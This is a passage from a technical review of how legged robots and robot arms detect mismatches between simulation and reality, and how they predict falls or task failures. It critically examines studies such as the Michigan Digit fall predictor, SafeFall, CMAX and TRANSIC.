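The unicycle model is a poor description of a four-legged robot because it leaves out legs, mass and balance, and cannot represent a fall. The quadruped still succeeded on all ten obstacle courses. The walking controller handled the legs, the robot moved at no more than 0.15 metres per second, and the navigation controller received fresh position measurements and had passed simulated tests with disturbances as large as the measured gap. The same model would be dangerous for a robot that had to place its feet on stepping stones, where an error of a few centimetres could cause a fall.

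A mismatch is also harmless if correcting it would not change what the robot does. In the vending-machine simulations where unsold stock was cheap to keep, no strategy earned over about 3% more than the outdated policy, even when demand shifted in all nine zones. That policy already filled the machines nearly to capacity, so knowing the new demand hardly changed the best order. Similarly, a robot that always walks slowly with short steps may need no correction when a floor is more slippery than the simulated one. In that case, an alarm would correctly detect the mismatch, but the operator would have no reason to stop the robot.

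### Measuring danger instead of size

To rank mismatches by danger, a monitor would have to estimate how much of the robot's safety margin each one will use up before the controller can correct it:

danger = margin lost before correction / margin left

Suppose a drone is 0.25 seconds from an opening with 3 cm to spare, and an unexpected gust pushes it towards the frame at 0.1 metres per second. It will drift 2.5 cm by the time it reaches the opening, so the ratio of drift to clearance is 0.83. The ratio would be about 0.01 if the nearest wall were 2 m away, and 0.23 if the gust pushed the drone along the length of the opening, where there are 11 cm to spare. The monitor therefore needs the direction of the error, the distance to the nearest failure and the time left. It also needs the unused thrust and turning rate, which determine how fast the controller can respond.

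On a walking robot, the distance to a fall is harder to write as a formula, but a simulator can estimate it. The monitor would start many simulated copies at the robot's current state, add the estimated mismatch, run the policy for a second or two and count the falls. The copies need the policy's current memory as well as the robot's position and speed, in case Wu and colleagues' first explanation is right. If none of 200 copies falls, the formula for scenario optimisation gives 95% confidence that the simulated risk is below 1.5%. The real risk could still be higher, because the copies include only the mismatches the monitor has estimated.

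This estimate can go wrong if the simulator still assumes the damaged hip can deliver 40 N·m, because the simulated copies will recover from pushes that would knock the real robot over. The monitor could record the highest torque each joint has recently delivered and list separately every simulated recovery that needs more. An operator would then know which recoveries depend on torque that no recent movement has confirmed, and could order a test movement before sending the robot onto a staircase.

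## Are walking robots warned before they fall?

A monitor can also predict the fall directly instead of detecting the mismatch. A fall predictor uses the body's recent motion to estimate whether the robot is about to lose its balance, whatever the cause, so nobody has to work out which mismatches are dangerous. But the alarm can only come after the body has begun to move abnormally, so how useful it is depends on how much time is left before the fall. A group at the University of Michigan has measured that time in three successive studies, first on a simulated model and then on Digit.

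### Sudden, gradual and intermittent faults

Mungai and Grizzle sort faults by their timing. An abrupt fault is a sudden change, such as a shove. An incipient fault builds up gradually, and an intermittent one comes and goes. Their next study, *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle, 2023), lists a hole in the ground as a cause of abrupt faults, scattered obstacles as a cause of intermittent ones, and discrepancies in the robot's model as a cause of incipient ones. Much of the simulation-to-reality gap, including worn gears and warming motors, is therefore incipient, although a load that drops onto a robot's back is an abrupt fault.

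Each class of fault is hard to predict for a different reason. A shove shows up clearly in the measurements but leaves little time before the fall. A gradual fault leaves more time, but its early measurements look almost the same as normal ones, a problem the Michigan group calls crowding. With an intermittent fault, the robot may still be swaying from one disturbance when the next arrives.

### Why 0.2 seconds

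All three studies require at least 0.2 seconds of lead time. Mungai and Grizzle took the figure from earlier work on reflexes for two-legged robots and note that the real minimum depends on the robot and how it tries to recover.

A shorter warning would be of little use, as a rough calculation shows. If a robot's mass is concentrated 1 m above its ankles and nothing holds it up, its lean eventually grows by a factor of e every √(1/9.81) = 0.32 seconds, so it nearly doubles in 0.2 seconds. A policy that runs at 50 Hz can take ten actions in that time, and it must use them to put a foot forward or get the robot's arms in front of its body.

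Lead time also depends on when a fall counts as complete. In the planar study, a fall is complete when any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground, or when its feet leave the ground. In the Digit studies, it is complete when the robot's centre of mass is below 10% of its starting height, by which time the robot is lying on the floor. The second definition gives a longer lead time for the same alarm, but the robot can no longer prevent the fall during the added time. An alarm 0.2 seconds before Digit's fall is complete would probably be too late to keep it on its feet.

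### From a planar model to Digit

Mungai and Grizzle began with a flat, four-link simulated robot based on a walking exoskeleton. They pushed it 800 times while running a simple controller meant to keep it standing. Half of the pushes lasted 0.075 seconds at up to 320 N, and the other half lasted one second at up to 46 N. They chose these ranges so that about half the runs ended in a fall.

If every measurement from a run that ends in a fall is labelled dangerous in the training data, the predictor learns to warn as early as possible. But it also raises false alarms, because two pushes of almost equal force look the same at first even if only one topples the robot. Mungai and Grizzle therefore labelled only the last part of each fall as dangerous, and searched for the longest period that gave no false alarms and no missed falls.

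A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, and a detector whose threshold came from safe runs both made no errors on test data. The support vector machine warned of falls an average of 0.48 seconds ahead for shoves and 0.97 seconds ahead for the longer pushes, and the other detector averaged 0.46 and 0.91. When one detector had to handle both kinds of push, the averages were 0.65 and 0.50 seconds. The support vector machine needs examples of falls, so the other detector would suit a robot that has rarely fallen.

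For Digit, Mungai and colleagues used three small neural networks in sequence. The first, the fault classifier, predicts whether the robot will fall. Its inputs include the position and velocity of the centre of mass and the angles of the torso, hips, knees and toes over the last ten time steps (about a quarter of a second). If it predicts a fall, the second network classifies the time left before the fall as up to one second, one to two seconds, or longer. If the time is in the shortest range, the third network estimates it more exactly. For the other two ranges, the system reports the lower end, 1 or 2 seconds.

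The classifier outputs a probability, so its threshold is adjustable. In one example, a threshold of 0.5 gave an average lead time of 1.79 seconds, with false alarms in 27% of safe runs. Raising it to 0.9 removed the false alarms and shortened the average lead time by 0.13 seconds.

Mungai and colleagues trained and validated the classifier on 1,600 simulated pushes, with no hardware data, and kept 200 more for testing. They also pushed the real Digit with a pole 81 times. It stayed up in 53 runs and began to fall in 28, and the classifier classified all 81 runs correctly. With 95% confidence, its false alarm rate under these conditions is below about 5.5% and its detection rate is above about 90%.

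This is good evidence that a fall predictor can transfer from simulation to a real robot. The 53 runs without an alarm also show that ordinary differences between the simulated and real Digit did not trigger the predictor. That is desirable in a fall alarm, but it makes the predictor useless for detecting a mismatch that has not yet begun to topple the robot.

The average response time was 0.99 seconds on hardware and 0.44 seconds in simulation. Mungai and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker pushes on the real robot, since weak pushes in simulation took about as long to detect. They could not measure lead time on hardware because they cut motor power when Digit began to fall, and a gantry caught it.

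### The online test

Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the same predictor live, 40 times a second. An alarm switched Digit from the group's standing controller to manufacturer Agility Robotics' own controller, which includes a fall-prevention strategy.

The 200 test pushes were first repeated in simulation. The lead time averaged 1.17 seconds and the response time 0.42 seconds, with no false alarms. The switch kept the robot upright in 97% of the runs that would otherwise have ended in a fall.

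The recovery rate is stronger evidence than the lead time because it shows that the warning came early enough to act on. But it doesn't show how much the alarm itself helped, because Prabhakaran and colleagues don't report how often the Agility controller would have survived the same pushes if it had been in charge from the start. About half of the 200 pushes were strong enough to cause a fall, so there were only about 100 safe runs in which a false alarm could have occurred. Seeing none in that many runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%.

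The predictor estimated its lead time at 1.14 seconds on average, close to the true 1.17. This agreement is less impressive because the online study appears to round true lead times the same way the predictor rounds its estimates. Mungai and colleagues did this in the 2023 study, rounding lead times above a second down to 1 or 2 seconds. With this rounding, the estimated and true lead times match exactly whenever the predictor picks the right interval. Without rounding, the classifier's average lead time in 2023 was 1.52 seconds.

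Prabhakaran and colleagues ran a small hardware test. They report 13 runs, but their counts of eight abrupt and six gradual pushes add up to 14. The predictor raised an alarm for four of the abrupt pushes and three of the gradual ones. The average lead time of 1.04 seconds is the predictor's estimate, not a measurement. The response times are also unknown because no force sensors recorded when each push began.

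The false alarm rate on hardware is also unknown. The recovery controller took over after each alarm, so when Digit stayed upright, there was no way to tell whether the alarm had prevented a fall or the robot had never been in danger. Testing without the recovery controller would have distinguished these cases but risked damaging the robot. The program was fast enough in the test, taking about 6 of the 25 milliseconds available for each prediction.

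### Pushes from new directions

All the training pushes hit the middle of Digit's back. To test the three networks on other pushes, Prabhakaran and colleagues simulated pushes at 16 points on the back, front and sides, some straight and some at angles of up to 45 degrees. They then trained the networks further on a few hundred simulated pushes, mostly to the sides, and repeated the test. Both tests ran offline on recorded simulations. The first three columns of figures describe the fault classifier, and the last gives the largest error of the network that estimates lead times of up to a second.

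| Predictor | Pushes | False alarms | Lead time | Response time | Largest error in estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As in training | 0% | 1.52 s | 0.44 s | 0.09 s |
| Original | New, straight | 8% | 1.35 s | 0.42 s | 1.79 s |
| Original | New, angled | 8% | 1.43 s | 0.41 s | 2.41 s |
| After further training | As in original training | 0% | 1.18 s | 0.62 s | 0.18 s |
| After further training | New, straight | 0% | 1.18 s | 0.59 s | 0.23 s |
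| After further training | New, angled | 0.3% | 1.26 s | 0.59 s | 0.32 s |

For sideways pushes, the original classifier's false alarm rate averaged 13%. Its inputs describe forward and backward motion, which makes sideways sway hard to classify. The estimate of remaining time degraded much more than the classification did. Its error was 2.41 seconds, which is very large for a network that should output numbers between 0 and 1, and a recovery program that relied on it might wait too long.

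According to the paper's text, the original classifier had lead times of 2.54 and 2.41 seconds for the new pushes, but this contradicts the paper's table. The table is more plausible because its response and lead times add up to the same total before and after the further training (1.35 + 0.42 = 1.18 + 0.59).

Further training removed nearly all the false alarms. It shortened the lead time on the new pushes by about 0.17 seconds, which still left it well above the minimum. But the engineers knew which pushes the predictor had handled badly and could simulate more of them. They could not do this for a mismatch that nobody had thought of.

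### What a push leaves out

The pushes in these experiments were very regular outside forces on a robot whose body and motors were unchanged. In simulation, Digit's standing controller could withstand abrupt pushes of up to 207 N and gradual ones of up to 29 N, so the outcome depended mostly on the force. Even the "gradual" pushes rose quickly, at 480 N per second, reaching their peak of at most 58 N within about 0.12 seconds and then holding steady. They represent a sustained lean against the robot much better than they represent a gearbox wearing out over months.

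A change in the robot itself can also move the boundary between safe and falling states. Suppose a 48 kg robot has its centre of mass 1 m above its ankles and balances with ankle torque alone. If the centre of mass is a distance x ahead of the ankles and moves forward at speed v, the robot can recover as long as

x + v/ω < τ_max / (mg), with ω = √(g/h) = 3.13 per second

where m is the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the height of the centre of mass and τ_max the highest ankle torque. With 40 N·m the limit is 8.5 cm. If the motors weaken to 30 N·m, it drops to 6.4 cm. A robot that is 4 cm forward and moving at 0.1 metres per second has a value of 7.2 cm, so it recovers with healthy motors and falls with weak ones. A predictor trained on the healthy robot would wait for 8.5 cm, which the weakened robot reaches about 0.3 seconds later. That delay is longer than the whole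 minimum lead time.

The controller is a second limitation. The Michigan group designed Digit's standing controller by conventional methods, to keep the centre of mass over the feet, so the results don't show how a policy trained in simulation behaves in the last second before a fall. Such a policy might take an unexpected step, or output actions unlike any in its training. Digit was also standing still throughout, while a walking robot spends much of each stride in a position from which it would fall if it did not take the next step.

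### Predicting unavoidable falls

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained a fall predictor for a learned walking policy on the Unitree G1. The predictor runs alongside the policy and does not intervene until it predicts that a fall is unavoidable. A second learned policy then takes over to protect the head and hands as the robot falls.

To produce falls, they disturbed the simulated robot with combinations of one to three causes, including pushes, slips, trips, sensor noise and delays of up to 200 milliseconds. Another cause was a true dynamics mismatch, with joint stiffness and damping between 0.2 and 3 times their normal values and the centre of mass moved by 10 cm. The resulting 81,920 runs cover far more of the reality gap than the pushes on Digit.

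The labels depend on time alone. If the robot hits the ground at time T, the first two thirds of the run count as safe and the last moments, of length w, count as falling. Training ignores everything in between, because nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall. For a run that ends after 3 seconds with w = 0.2, the first 2 seconds are safe, the next 0.8 are ignored and the last 0.2 are falling. The choice of w controls how early the predictor warns:

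| Length w labelled as falling | Stable states wrongly flagged | Average lead time | Flagged states in ten minutes at 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s | 12 |
| 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s | 18 |
| 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s | 48 |

The published rate is per state, not per run, and the last column shows that rate multiplied by 30,000 time steps. Errors probably come in clusters, so the number of separate alarms would be lower. Meng and colleagues report the lead time of 0.41 seconds for a w of 0.1 seconds in their text, but for a w of 0.2 seconds in their table.

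The word "unavoidable" is too strong, because Meng and colleagues didn't test whether another controller could have saved the robot from the states labelled as falling. More importantly for the reality gap, they report only one average warning time across all the causes. A predictor could give half a second of warning for a push and almost none for a badly wrong joint stiffness, and the average would not show the difference.

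In tests on the real G1, the robot was pushed from several directions as it walked, stepped off a 30 cm platform, and was tripped with a rope while running at 3 metres per second. The protective policy was triggered by strong disturbances but not by gentle pushes. The paper reports no false alarms, but it doesn't give the number of trials or how far ahead of a fall the warning came on hardware. In a motion-capture measurement, the protective policy reduced the peak impulse of a fall by 22% compared with only damping the joints. The paper's abstract gives much larger reductions, 68% in contact force and 78% in joint torque, but these come from simulation and compare the protective policy with a walking policy that carries on through the impact.

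Meng and colleagues also had to retrain the predictor when they switched to a walking policy with a different gait. A software update to the policy could therefore make the predictor's warnings less reliable, even if the robot itself had not changed.

### Monitors that ask what can still be saved

Newer monitors predict what will happen if the robot responds in a particular way. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, trained one network to estimate whether a humanoid can finish a flip without falling in the next second, and another to estimate whether it could still abort and land on its feet. If neither is likely, the robot switches to a protective fall.

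With false alarms limited to at most 1% of runs, predictors of the SafeFall type retrained for a simulated front flip on the G1 caught 79–86% of falls, with average lead times of 0.21 to 0.32 seconds. The new network caught 92%, with an average lead time of 0.42 seconds. A flip lasts only one to two seconds, so lead times from walking don't carry over to faster movements.

A hardware test by Ju and colleagues comes closest to measuring a lead time for a learned policy on a real humanoid. In 13 side flips by a LimX Oli robot, the network flagged all five failures and none of the eight successes. The alarms came an average of 0.544 seconds before the "corresponding simulated termination", which is a time taken from simulation, not the measured moment of impact. With only eight successful flips, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 31%. Ju and colleagues list sim-to-real gaps among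 the general reasons why flips fail, but they don't say what caused these five failures.

The warning often left enough time to act. In 18 further trials, some with added disturbances, the chosen policy achieved its aim 15 times. Ju and colleagues had made the alarm more sensitive for these trials to provoke more switches, so the results are little guide to how often it would interrupt a good flip.

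*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing a mismatch, though in simulation. Its monitor estimates whether a separate balancing policy could still bring a walking G1 humanoid to a standstill, and hands control to that policy when recovery becomes doubtful or the state is unfamiliar. Under the most severe pushes, the monitor predicted failure with high confidence on average 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. It never intervened in 4,096 undisturbed runs.

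They then degraded the walking policy with severe sensor noise and blackouts. Without pushes, the robot fell in 35% of runs. The monitor cut this to 11% but intervened in 93% of runs, so in at least 58% of runs it interrupted a robot that would probably have stayed up. Those alarms correctly detected a fault but wrongly predicted a fall. Feng and colleagues give no separate lead time for the degraded policy, and their hardware demonstration is qualitative.

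A warning is less useful if the robot can't carry out the planned response. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a G1 humanoid can stop safely when an operator orders it to. In simulation, their stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of about 180,000 starting states taken from human motion recordings, but it became unreliable at speeds above 2 to 3 metres per second. They also triggered a stop ten times in each of 59 simulated movements, near the riskiest moment. The robot fell in 9 of 510 attempts during movements that their monitor rated as easy to stop, and in all 30 attempts during those it rated as hardest. A program could use such a rating to slow a robot down before an emergency stop becomes impossible.

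### Real faults on real robots

Hardware studies of damaged legged robots mostly aim to keep them walking. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a policy that infers a loss of motor power from the robot's recent motion and compensates for it. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes specialised policies trained for different motor failures on a Unitree Go2 and tested in simulation and on the robot. Neither paper's policies are meant to give a warning.

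In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) trained a network to detect damage using real recordings of an intact four-legged robot, then tested it on recordings with one leg missing. For the two front legs, it flagged 97–99.9% of the damaged samples, but also 16–18% of the healthy ones. The analysis ran offline and the leg was missing from the start, so the study didn't measure how long before a fall a warning would come. The robot also used a hand-designed gait, so the results provide little evidence about policies trained in simulation.

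None of these studies reports a lead time on hardware for a learned walking policy under a true dynamics mismatch, such as a wrong payload, low friction or a weak motor. RAPT's hardware test, which had an 89% detection rate, and CARO's payload trials also report no such lead time.

Falls in ordinary service could help test fall warnings if someone had established their causes and kept the sensor data from the seconds before. The falls in these hardware studies mostly follow deliberate disturbances. *ReLoco* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk and to get up again, is unusual in counting them. One of 10 disturbances during walking caused a fall, as did three of 11 during running, and the hardware's protection system ended one more run. The robot got up and resumed its task after all four falls. In a separate set of 30 recoveries, getting up took 2.6 seconds on average. If a robot recovers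 this well, a missed warning delays it by a few seconds, but the fall could do more harm if the robot is carrying something or standing next to a person.

A weak motor would be the easiest mismatch to test properly. While the robot walks under a slack safety cable, the control software can reduce one joint's torque by a chosen amount, at a time recorded to the millisecond. A force sensor in the cable records when the robot can no longer support itself. If 29 such falls in a row each came with at least 0.2 seconds of warning, an engineer could say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of falls of that kind would come with that much warning.

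## Are robot arms and hands warned before a task fails?

A robot arm bolted to a bench cannot fall over, so when something goes wrong it can usually stop and hold its position while a person or program decides what to do. Even a late warning may therefore be useful. But the failure often happens to an object rather than to the arm, and the robot's own sensors may barely detect it.

If an arm drops a 50 g rod held half a metre from its shoulder joint, the torque at the shoulder falls by 0.05 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 0.25 N·m, which is too little to trigger an alarm set at 2 N·m. Contact can also be too brief for a slow filter to detect. A momentum residual, which can detect collisions without touch sensors, reaches only about 10% of the contact torque during a 50-millisecond contact if its gain is 2 per second.

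A robot arm may handle a new part every minute, while a walking robot keeps the same legs, so an unexpected mass can be normal for an arm. Calibration moves, such as swinging or poking a new object, can reveal some of its properties, but they take time.

Stopping the robot doesn't save every task either. An object that slips out of a robot hand falls 5 cm in a tenth of a second, and a spill can't be undone. The useful deadline for a warning is therefore the last moment when the robot can still rescue the task. That moment may come long before the task officially fails, or many seconds after the first sign of trouble.

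### Predicting failure before the run

The earliest possible warning comes before the robot moves. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) predicted which starting conditions would make two real machines fail. One was a UR3E, a small robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block to a target. It used a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a planned movement in several steps. They trained the policy in a flat simulation that contained the block and the pusher but no arm. The other was a small F1-Tenth racing car, which followed a winding path using a conventional feedback controller rather than a learned policy.

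For the arm, the researchers first simulated 900 starting positions of the block at various noise levels to find those from which the policy failed even in the simulator. They then ran the real arm from 10 positions rated as safe in simulation, choosing ones from which the block would travel widely. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, to these results to predict a risk score for any starting position. The last 10 runs started far from earlier ones, at positions the model rated as safe at that point, and so were likely to reveal positions wrongly rated as safe. The car needed 30 hardware runs, and its risk score depended on the width of the path and the requested speed.

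Parashar and colleagues tested the predictions on 20 new hardware runs per machine:

| Test runs | Correct using simulation alone | Correct using simulation and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, failed runs | 11% | 89% |
| Arm, successful runs | 91% | 82% |
| Car, failed runs | 36% | 100% |
| Car, successful runs | 100% | 100% |

The arm's percentages correspond to nine failures and eleven successes. The simulation alone predicted one of the nine failures. Adding the hardware runs raised this to eight but also produced one more false warning. The improvement is large, but nine failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely: the 95% confidence interval for the 89% figure runs from about 52% to nearly 100%.

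Most of the arm's gap came from its limited workspace, which the flat simulation ignored. A geometric model of the arm would probably have revealed many of its failures without any hardware runs. The car is a more convincing case because it failed at lower speeds than its model predicted. The model left out sideways slip, and nobody knew in advance at what speed slip would start to matter.

These predictions give the operator plenty of time to move the block or slow the car. But they depend only on the starting conditions, so if someone wet the table halfway through a push, the predicted risk would stay the same. The method also needs more hardware runs when more starting conditions vary. The block always started at the same angle, and covering a range of angles with the same spacing between runs would take about 20^1.5, or 90, runs instead of 20.

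### Checking the model after every action

During a run, a robot can compare the result of each action with what its model predicted. Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*, built this check into a planner called CMAX. The planner uses a model f̂ to search for a route to the goal, and the robot carries out the first action, a, from its current state, s. If it ends up in state s′, the model was wrong about that action when

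d(s′, f̂(s, a)) > ξ

where d is a distance between states and ξ is the discrepancy threshold. Vemula and colleagues assume that a lower-level controller can correct anything smaller than ξ. The threshold therefore reflects what the robot can tolerate, whereas RAPT's limits reflect how much its prediction errors normally vary.

After one failed attempt, CMAX heavily penalizes the same action in every state within a distance δ of the one where the prediction failed, then plans a new route. It doesn't try to repair the model, and it doesn't need to identify whether the cause was a heavy object or a weak motor.

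Vemula and colleagues tested this on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The robot had to carry a heavy dumbbell past an obstacle, but its model was for a light object. When it tried to lift the dumbbell over the obstacle, the arm reached its torque limits and stopped rising. CMAX penalized the upward movements and routed the dumbbell behind the obstacle instead. The task took 25.8 seconds, compared with 22.8 seconds for a light wooden block that the arm could lift over.

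In another test, one shoulder joint didn't work, although the model assumed that it did. The arm reached its goal in 32.4 seconds using its other joints, compared with 25.8 seconds with the joint working. The paper gives one time for each condition and no count of repeated hardware trials. In a simulated version of this test, CMAX succeeded in all ten trials, while a planner that updated its model succeeded in three.

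In both hardware tests, the discrepancy appeared only after an action had failed, but early enough to save the task. There was time to recover because the arm could stop halfway through a lift and still hold the dumbbell. If a walking robot's weak hip is first detected during a recovery step, the robot may not have time to take another step.

CMAX guarantees that the robot will reach its goal if there is always a route that avoids the actions already marked as wrong. The number of steps is guaranteed to be at most the square of the number of states. The dumbbell task had 8,000 states, so the limit was 64 million steps, although the robot needed only 36. Because the limit is so loose, the guarantee is useful mainly for its condition, which shows when CMAX can be relied on to reach the goal. Some ordinary tasks violate that condition. If a door has a spring that the model lacks, the model wrongly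 predicts the result of every attempt to open it, and no unmarked route exists. *CMAX++* (2020) offers a guarantee under a different condition, that the model never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal.

The spring-loaded door would be an easy case for a monitor. If the prediction error exceeded ξ on nearly every recent action, a program could warn the operator that the model was wrong for the whole task. CMAX has no such alarm, but it already computes the necessary signal.

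Choosing the threshold is harder when nobody knows what the fault will be. For a simulated pushing task with hidden obstacles, Vemula and colleagues chose the threshold ξ to match the discrepancies that occur when an object hits an obstacle, and the radius δ to match the obstacles' size. An operator would rarely have this information about a new fault. In their tests, CMAX ruled out good actions when the radius was too large, and the robot had to run into the same obstacle many times when it was too small.

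### Predicting the model's error before acting

A robot can avoid some failed attempts by learning in advance where its model is unreliable. LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022), in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, trained networks called model-deviation estimators for this purpose. They recorded what happened when a real arm carried out its plans and measured the distance d between each actual result and the model's prediction. The network learned to predict that distance from the state and the action alone. The planner then uses a model only where

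d̂(s, a) < d_max

d̂ is the predicted deviation, and d_max is the largest error the task can tolerate. Because the network predicts a distance rather than a "reliable" or "unreliable" label, an engineer can use the same network with a strict limit for a narrow drawer and a looser one for a wide box.

Underestimating the deviation is worse than overestimating it, because the robot may then carry out a bad plan. The training loss therefore penalises underestimates more heavily:

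L = c₁ max(0, d − d̂)² + c₂ max(0, d̂ − d)², with c₁ > c₂

Suppose a rod dropped into a box lands either 2 or 12 cm from its predicted position, with equal probability. If underestimates and overestimates of this error are penalized equally, the best prediction of the error is the average, 7 cm, and a planner with an 8 cm limit would allow the drop. If the penalty for underestimates (c₁) is four times the penalty for overestimates (c₂), the best prediction rises to 10 cm and the planner rejects the drop.

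LaGrassa and Kroemer tested the method on a Franka Panda arm that placed steel rods in a box or a partly closed drawer. The robot could predict the result with either a physics simulator or simple formulas, such as one that treats a gripped rod as rigidly attached to the hand. The table shows how far the real result was from each model's prediction, and how accurately the network predicted that distance.

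| Action | Model | Average deviation | Average error of the predicted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a rod | Pick-and-place formula | 0.4 cm | 0.2 cm |
| Pick up a rod | Simulator | 4.7 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Lift and drop a rod | Pick-and-place formula | 8.3 cm | 1.9 cm |
| Lift and drop a rod | Simulator | 11.0 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Open the drawer | Drawer formula | 2.1 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Open the drawer | Simulator | 7.0 cm | 1.2 cm |

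The simulator was the less accurate model in all three cases. When the arm picked up a rod near the drawer, for example, its joints sometimes hit the drawer in simulation but not in reality.

The estimators helped the planner avoid a failure that might not have shown up in the arm's joints until too late. When the planner used only the formula, it often had the arm grip a rod by its end, where a real rod tends to pivot and fall. With the estimators, it learned to rely on the formula mainly when the arm gripped the rod near its centre. But a planner that used only the simulator also succeeded often, so the clearest benefit was speed. On the drawer task, planning took an average of 3.7 seconds with the estimators and 103 seconds with the simulator alone.

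A network can also predict a small deviation for a situation it has never seen. LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, replaced it with a Gaussian process and tightened the test to

μ(s, a) + βσ(s, a) < d_max

where μ is the predicted deviation, σ its uncertainty and β the required caution. They set d_max to 0.1 and β to 2. An action with a predicted deviation of 0.04 passes if the uncertainty is 0.02 but fails if it is 0.04. The robot can thus reject an action because it has too little data about it.

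They tested this on a real arm that had to pour 15 millilitres of water into a plant pot and spill no more than 5. The arm's model did not include the plant, whose leaves could deflect the water. The arm learned to pour below the leaves, where the simple model was accurate. The paper reports an improvement of about 80% after four practice runs. This figure is very rough because there were five test problems after each round of practice, so one more success changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

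The estimators don't account for changes in the robot after training. A worn gripper pad would make rods slip more often, but the predicted deviation would stay the same because wear is not among the inputs. A monitor could detect the wear by comparing each actual deviation with the predicted one, but neither paper includes this comparison. In the table, a deviation of 8 cm is normal when the arm drops a rod, but 20 times the average when it picks one up with the formula as its model. A fixed threshold like the one in CMAX would treat both cases alike.

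### A simulator that follows the real scene

The methods described so far compare the model with reality after an action. *Real-is-Sim* (Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead runs a simulator throughout the task and corrects it 60 times a second. The simulator renders an image of its scene and compares it with images from real cameras. If a simulated block is in the wrong place, the simulator applies a fictitious force and torque to push it towards its real position. The policy receives only the simulator's state and commands only the simulated arm, whose joint angles the real arm copies.

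Abou-Chakra and colleagues tested the system on pushing a T-shaped block, with policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. A policy trained on 30 demonstrations recorded with the real robot succeeded in about 57% of 60 hardware trials. Adding 30 simulated demonstrations of situations where it had failed raised the success rate to 80%. These results show that the corrected simulator is accurate enough for controlling the robot in this task, but they do not use the size of the correction as an alarm.

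The fictitious force could plausibly serve as a warning. Like a torque residual, it represents motion that the simulated physics cannot explain, but it acts on the object instead of the joints. If the gripper dropped a light rod, the force would rise as the real rod fell away from the simulated hand, even if the joint torques hardly changed.

The signal would depend on whether a mismatch affects the motion. Suppose the friction coefficient under a block is 0.3 in the simulator and 0.5 in reality. During a slow, steady push through its centre, the block moves with the pusher in both cases, so almost no correction is needed. If the pusher stops suddenly at 0.3 metres per second, the simulated block slides on for 1.5 cm and the real one for 0.9 cm, so the correction has to make up the 0.6 cm difference. This would be useful for an alarm, because the friction error causes little harm until the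 arm moves fast.

However, a small correction wouldn't always mean a small gap. If the arm hides the block from the cameras, there is no image error to produce a force. The published system also corrects only the objects, so a weak motor in the real arm would change the visual forces only once it affected the block. The weak motor would show up directly as a difference between the real and simulated joint angles, so a monitor would have to check both the joint angles and the visual forces.

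A large correction can also be misleading, since a shadow or reflection could change the image when nothing has moved. Sometimes a collision in the simulator blocks the correction. Policies trained on demonstrations made entirely in simulation passed too close to the block, and the simulated arm hit it when the real arm did not. The simulator's collision rules then kept the block from moving to where the cameras showed it, and tracking failed more often. A monitor could detect this by checking whether the image error shrinks after a correction. If a large force persists and the error remains, the simulator no longer matches the real scene, and the policy is acting on false information.

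Abou-Chakra and colleagues suggest estimating friction and mass online to make the simulator more accurate. This would reduce the correction after a real change, just as updating the crane model in AWARE would have hidden a weakening motor. A monitor would then need to track the estimated parameters as well as the correction, or keep a second simulator with fixed parameters.

### Learning when a person would intervene

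People can often see that a grasp is going wrong before any measurement crosses a threshold. In *TRANSIC*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this ability to transfer policies trained in simulation to a real arm that assembled a square table. An operator watched each run and took over with a hand controller when the arm behaved abnormally or got stuck.

The recordings trained two parts of a new network. One predicts the operator's correction, the difference between the joint positions before and after the intervention. The other, a gate, predicts whether the operator would have intervened at all. In later runs, the gate decides when to add the learned correction to the original policy's action. Jiang and colleagues compared this with letting a person decide when to apply the same learned corrections, in 20 trials per task:

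| Task | Recorded runs | Human corrections | Success with learned gate | Success with a person deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise | 20 | 62 | 100% | 100% |
| Reach and grasp | 100 | 434 | 95% | 95% |
| Insert | 90 | 489 | 45% | 50% |
| Screw | 17 | 58 | 85% | 85% |

The only difference was one more successful insertion with a person in charge, so judged by the final result, the learned gate timed corrections about as well as a person did. But it may have opened at different moments, because a gate that applied harmless corrections too often could reach the same success rate. The comparison includes no false alarm rate or warning time.

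Half the insertion attempts failed even when a person chose the timing of corrections. A better detector alone would therefore have helped little, and the robot needed better corrections.

Jiang and colleagues also deliberately enlarged five kinds of gap, including errors in perception, dynamics and the shape of objects. Their method succeeded in 77% of trials on average, compared with 18% for the best alternative. This is strong evidence that human corrections help with very different mismatches. However, the system learns to compensate for a mismatch without identifying it, so an open gate is of little help in finding the cause.

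The gate would also make a noisy alarm, because people made an average of three to five corrections per recorded run. The training labels are also late, because an operator has to notice a problem before intervening. Jiang and colleagues note that people still have to decide when to intervene while recording the training data, and suggest that failure detectors could do this instead.

### Warning in time to try again

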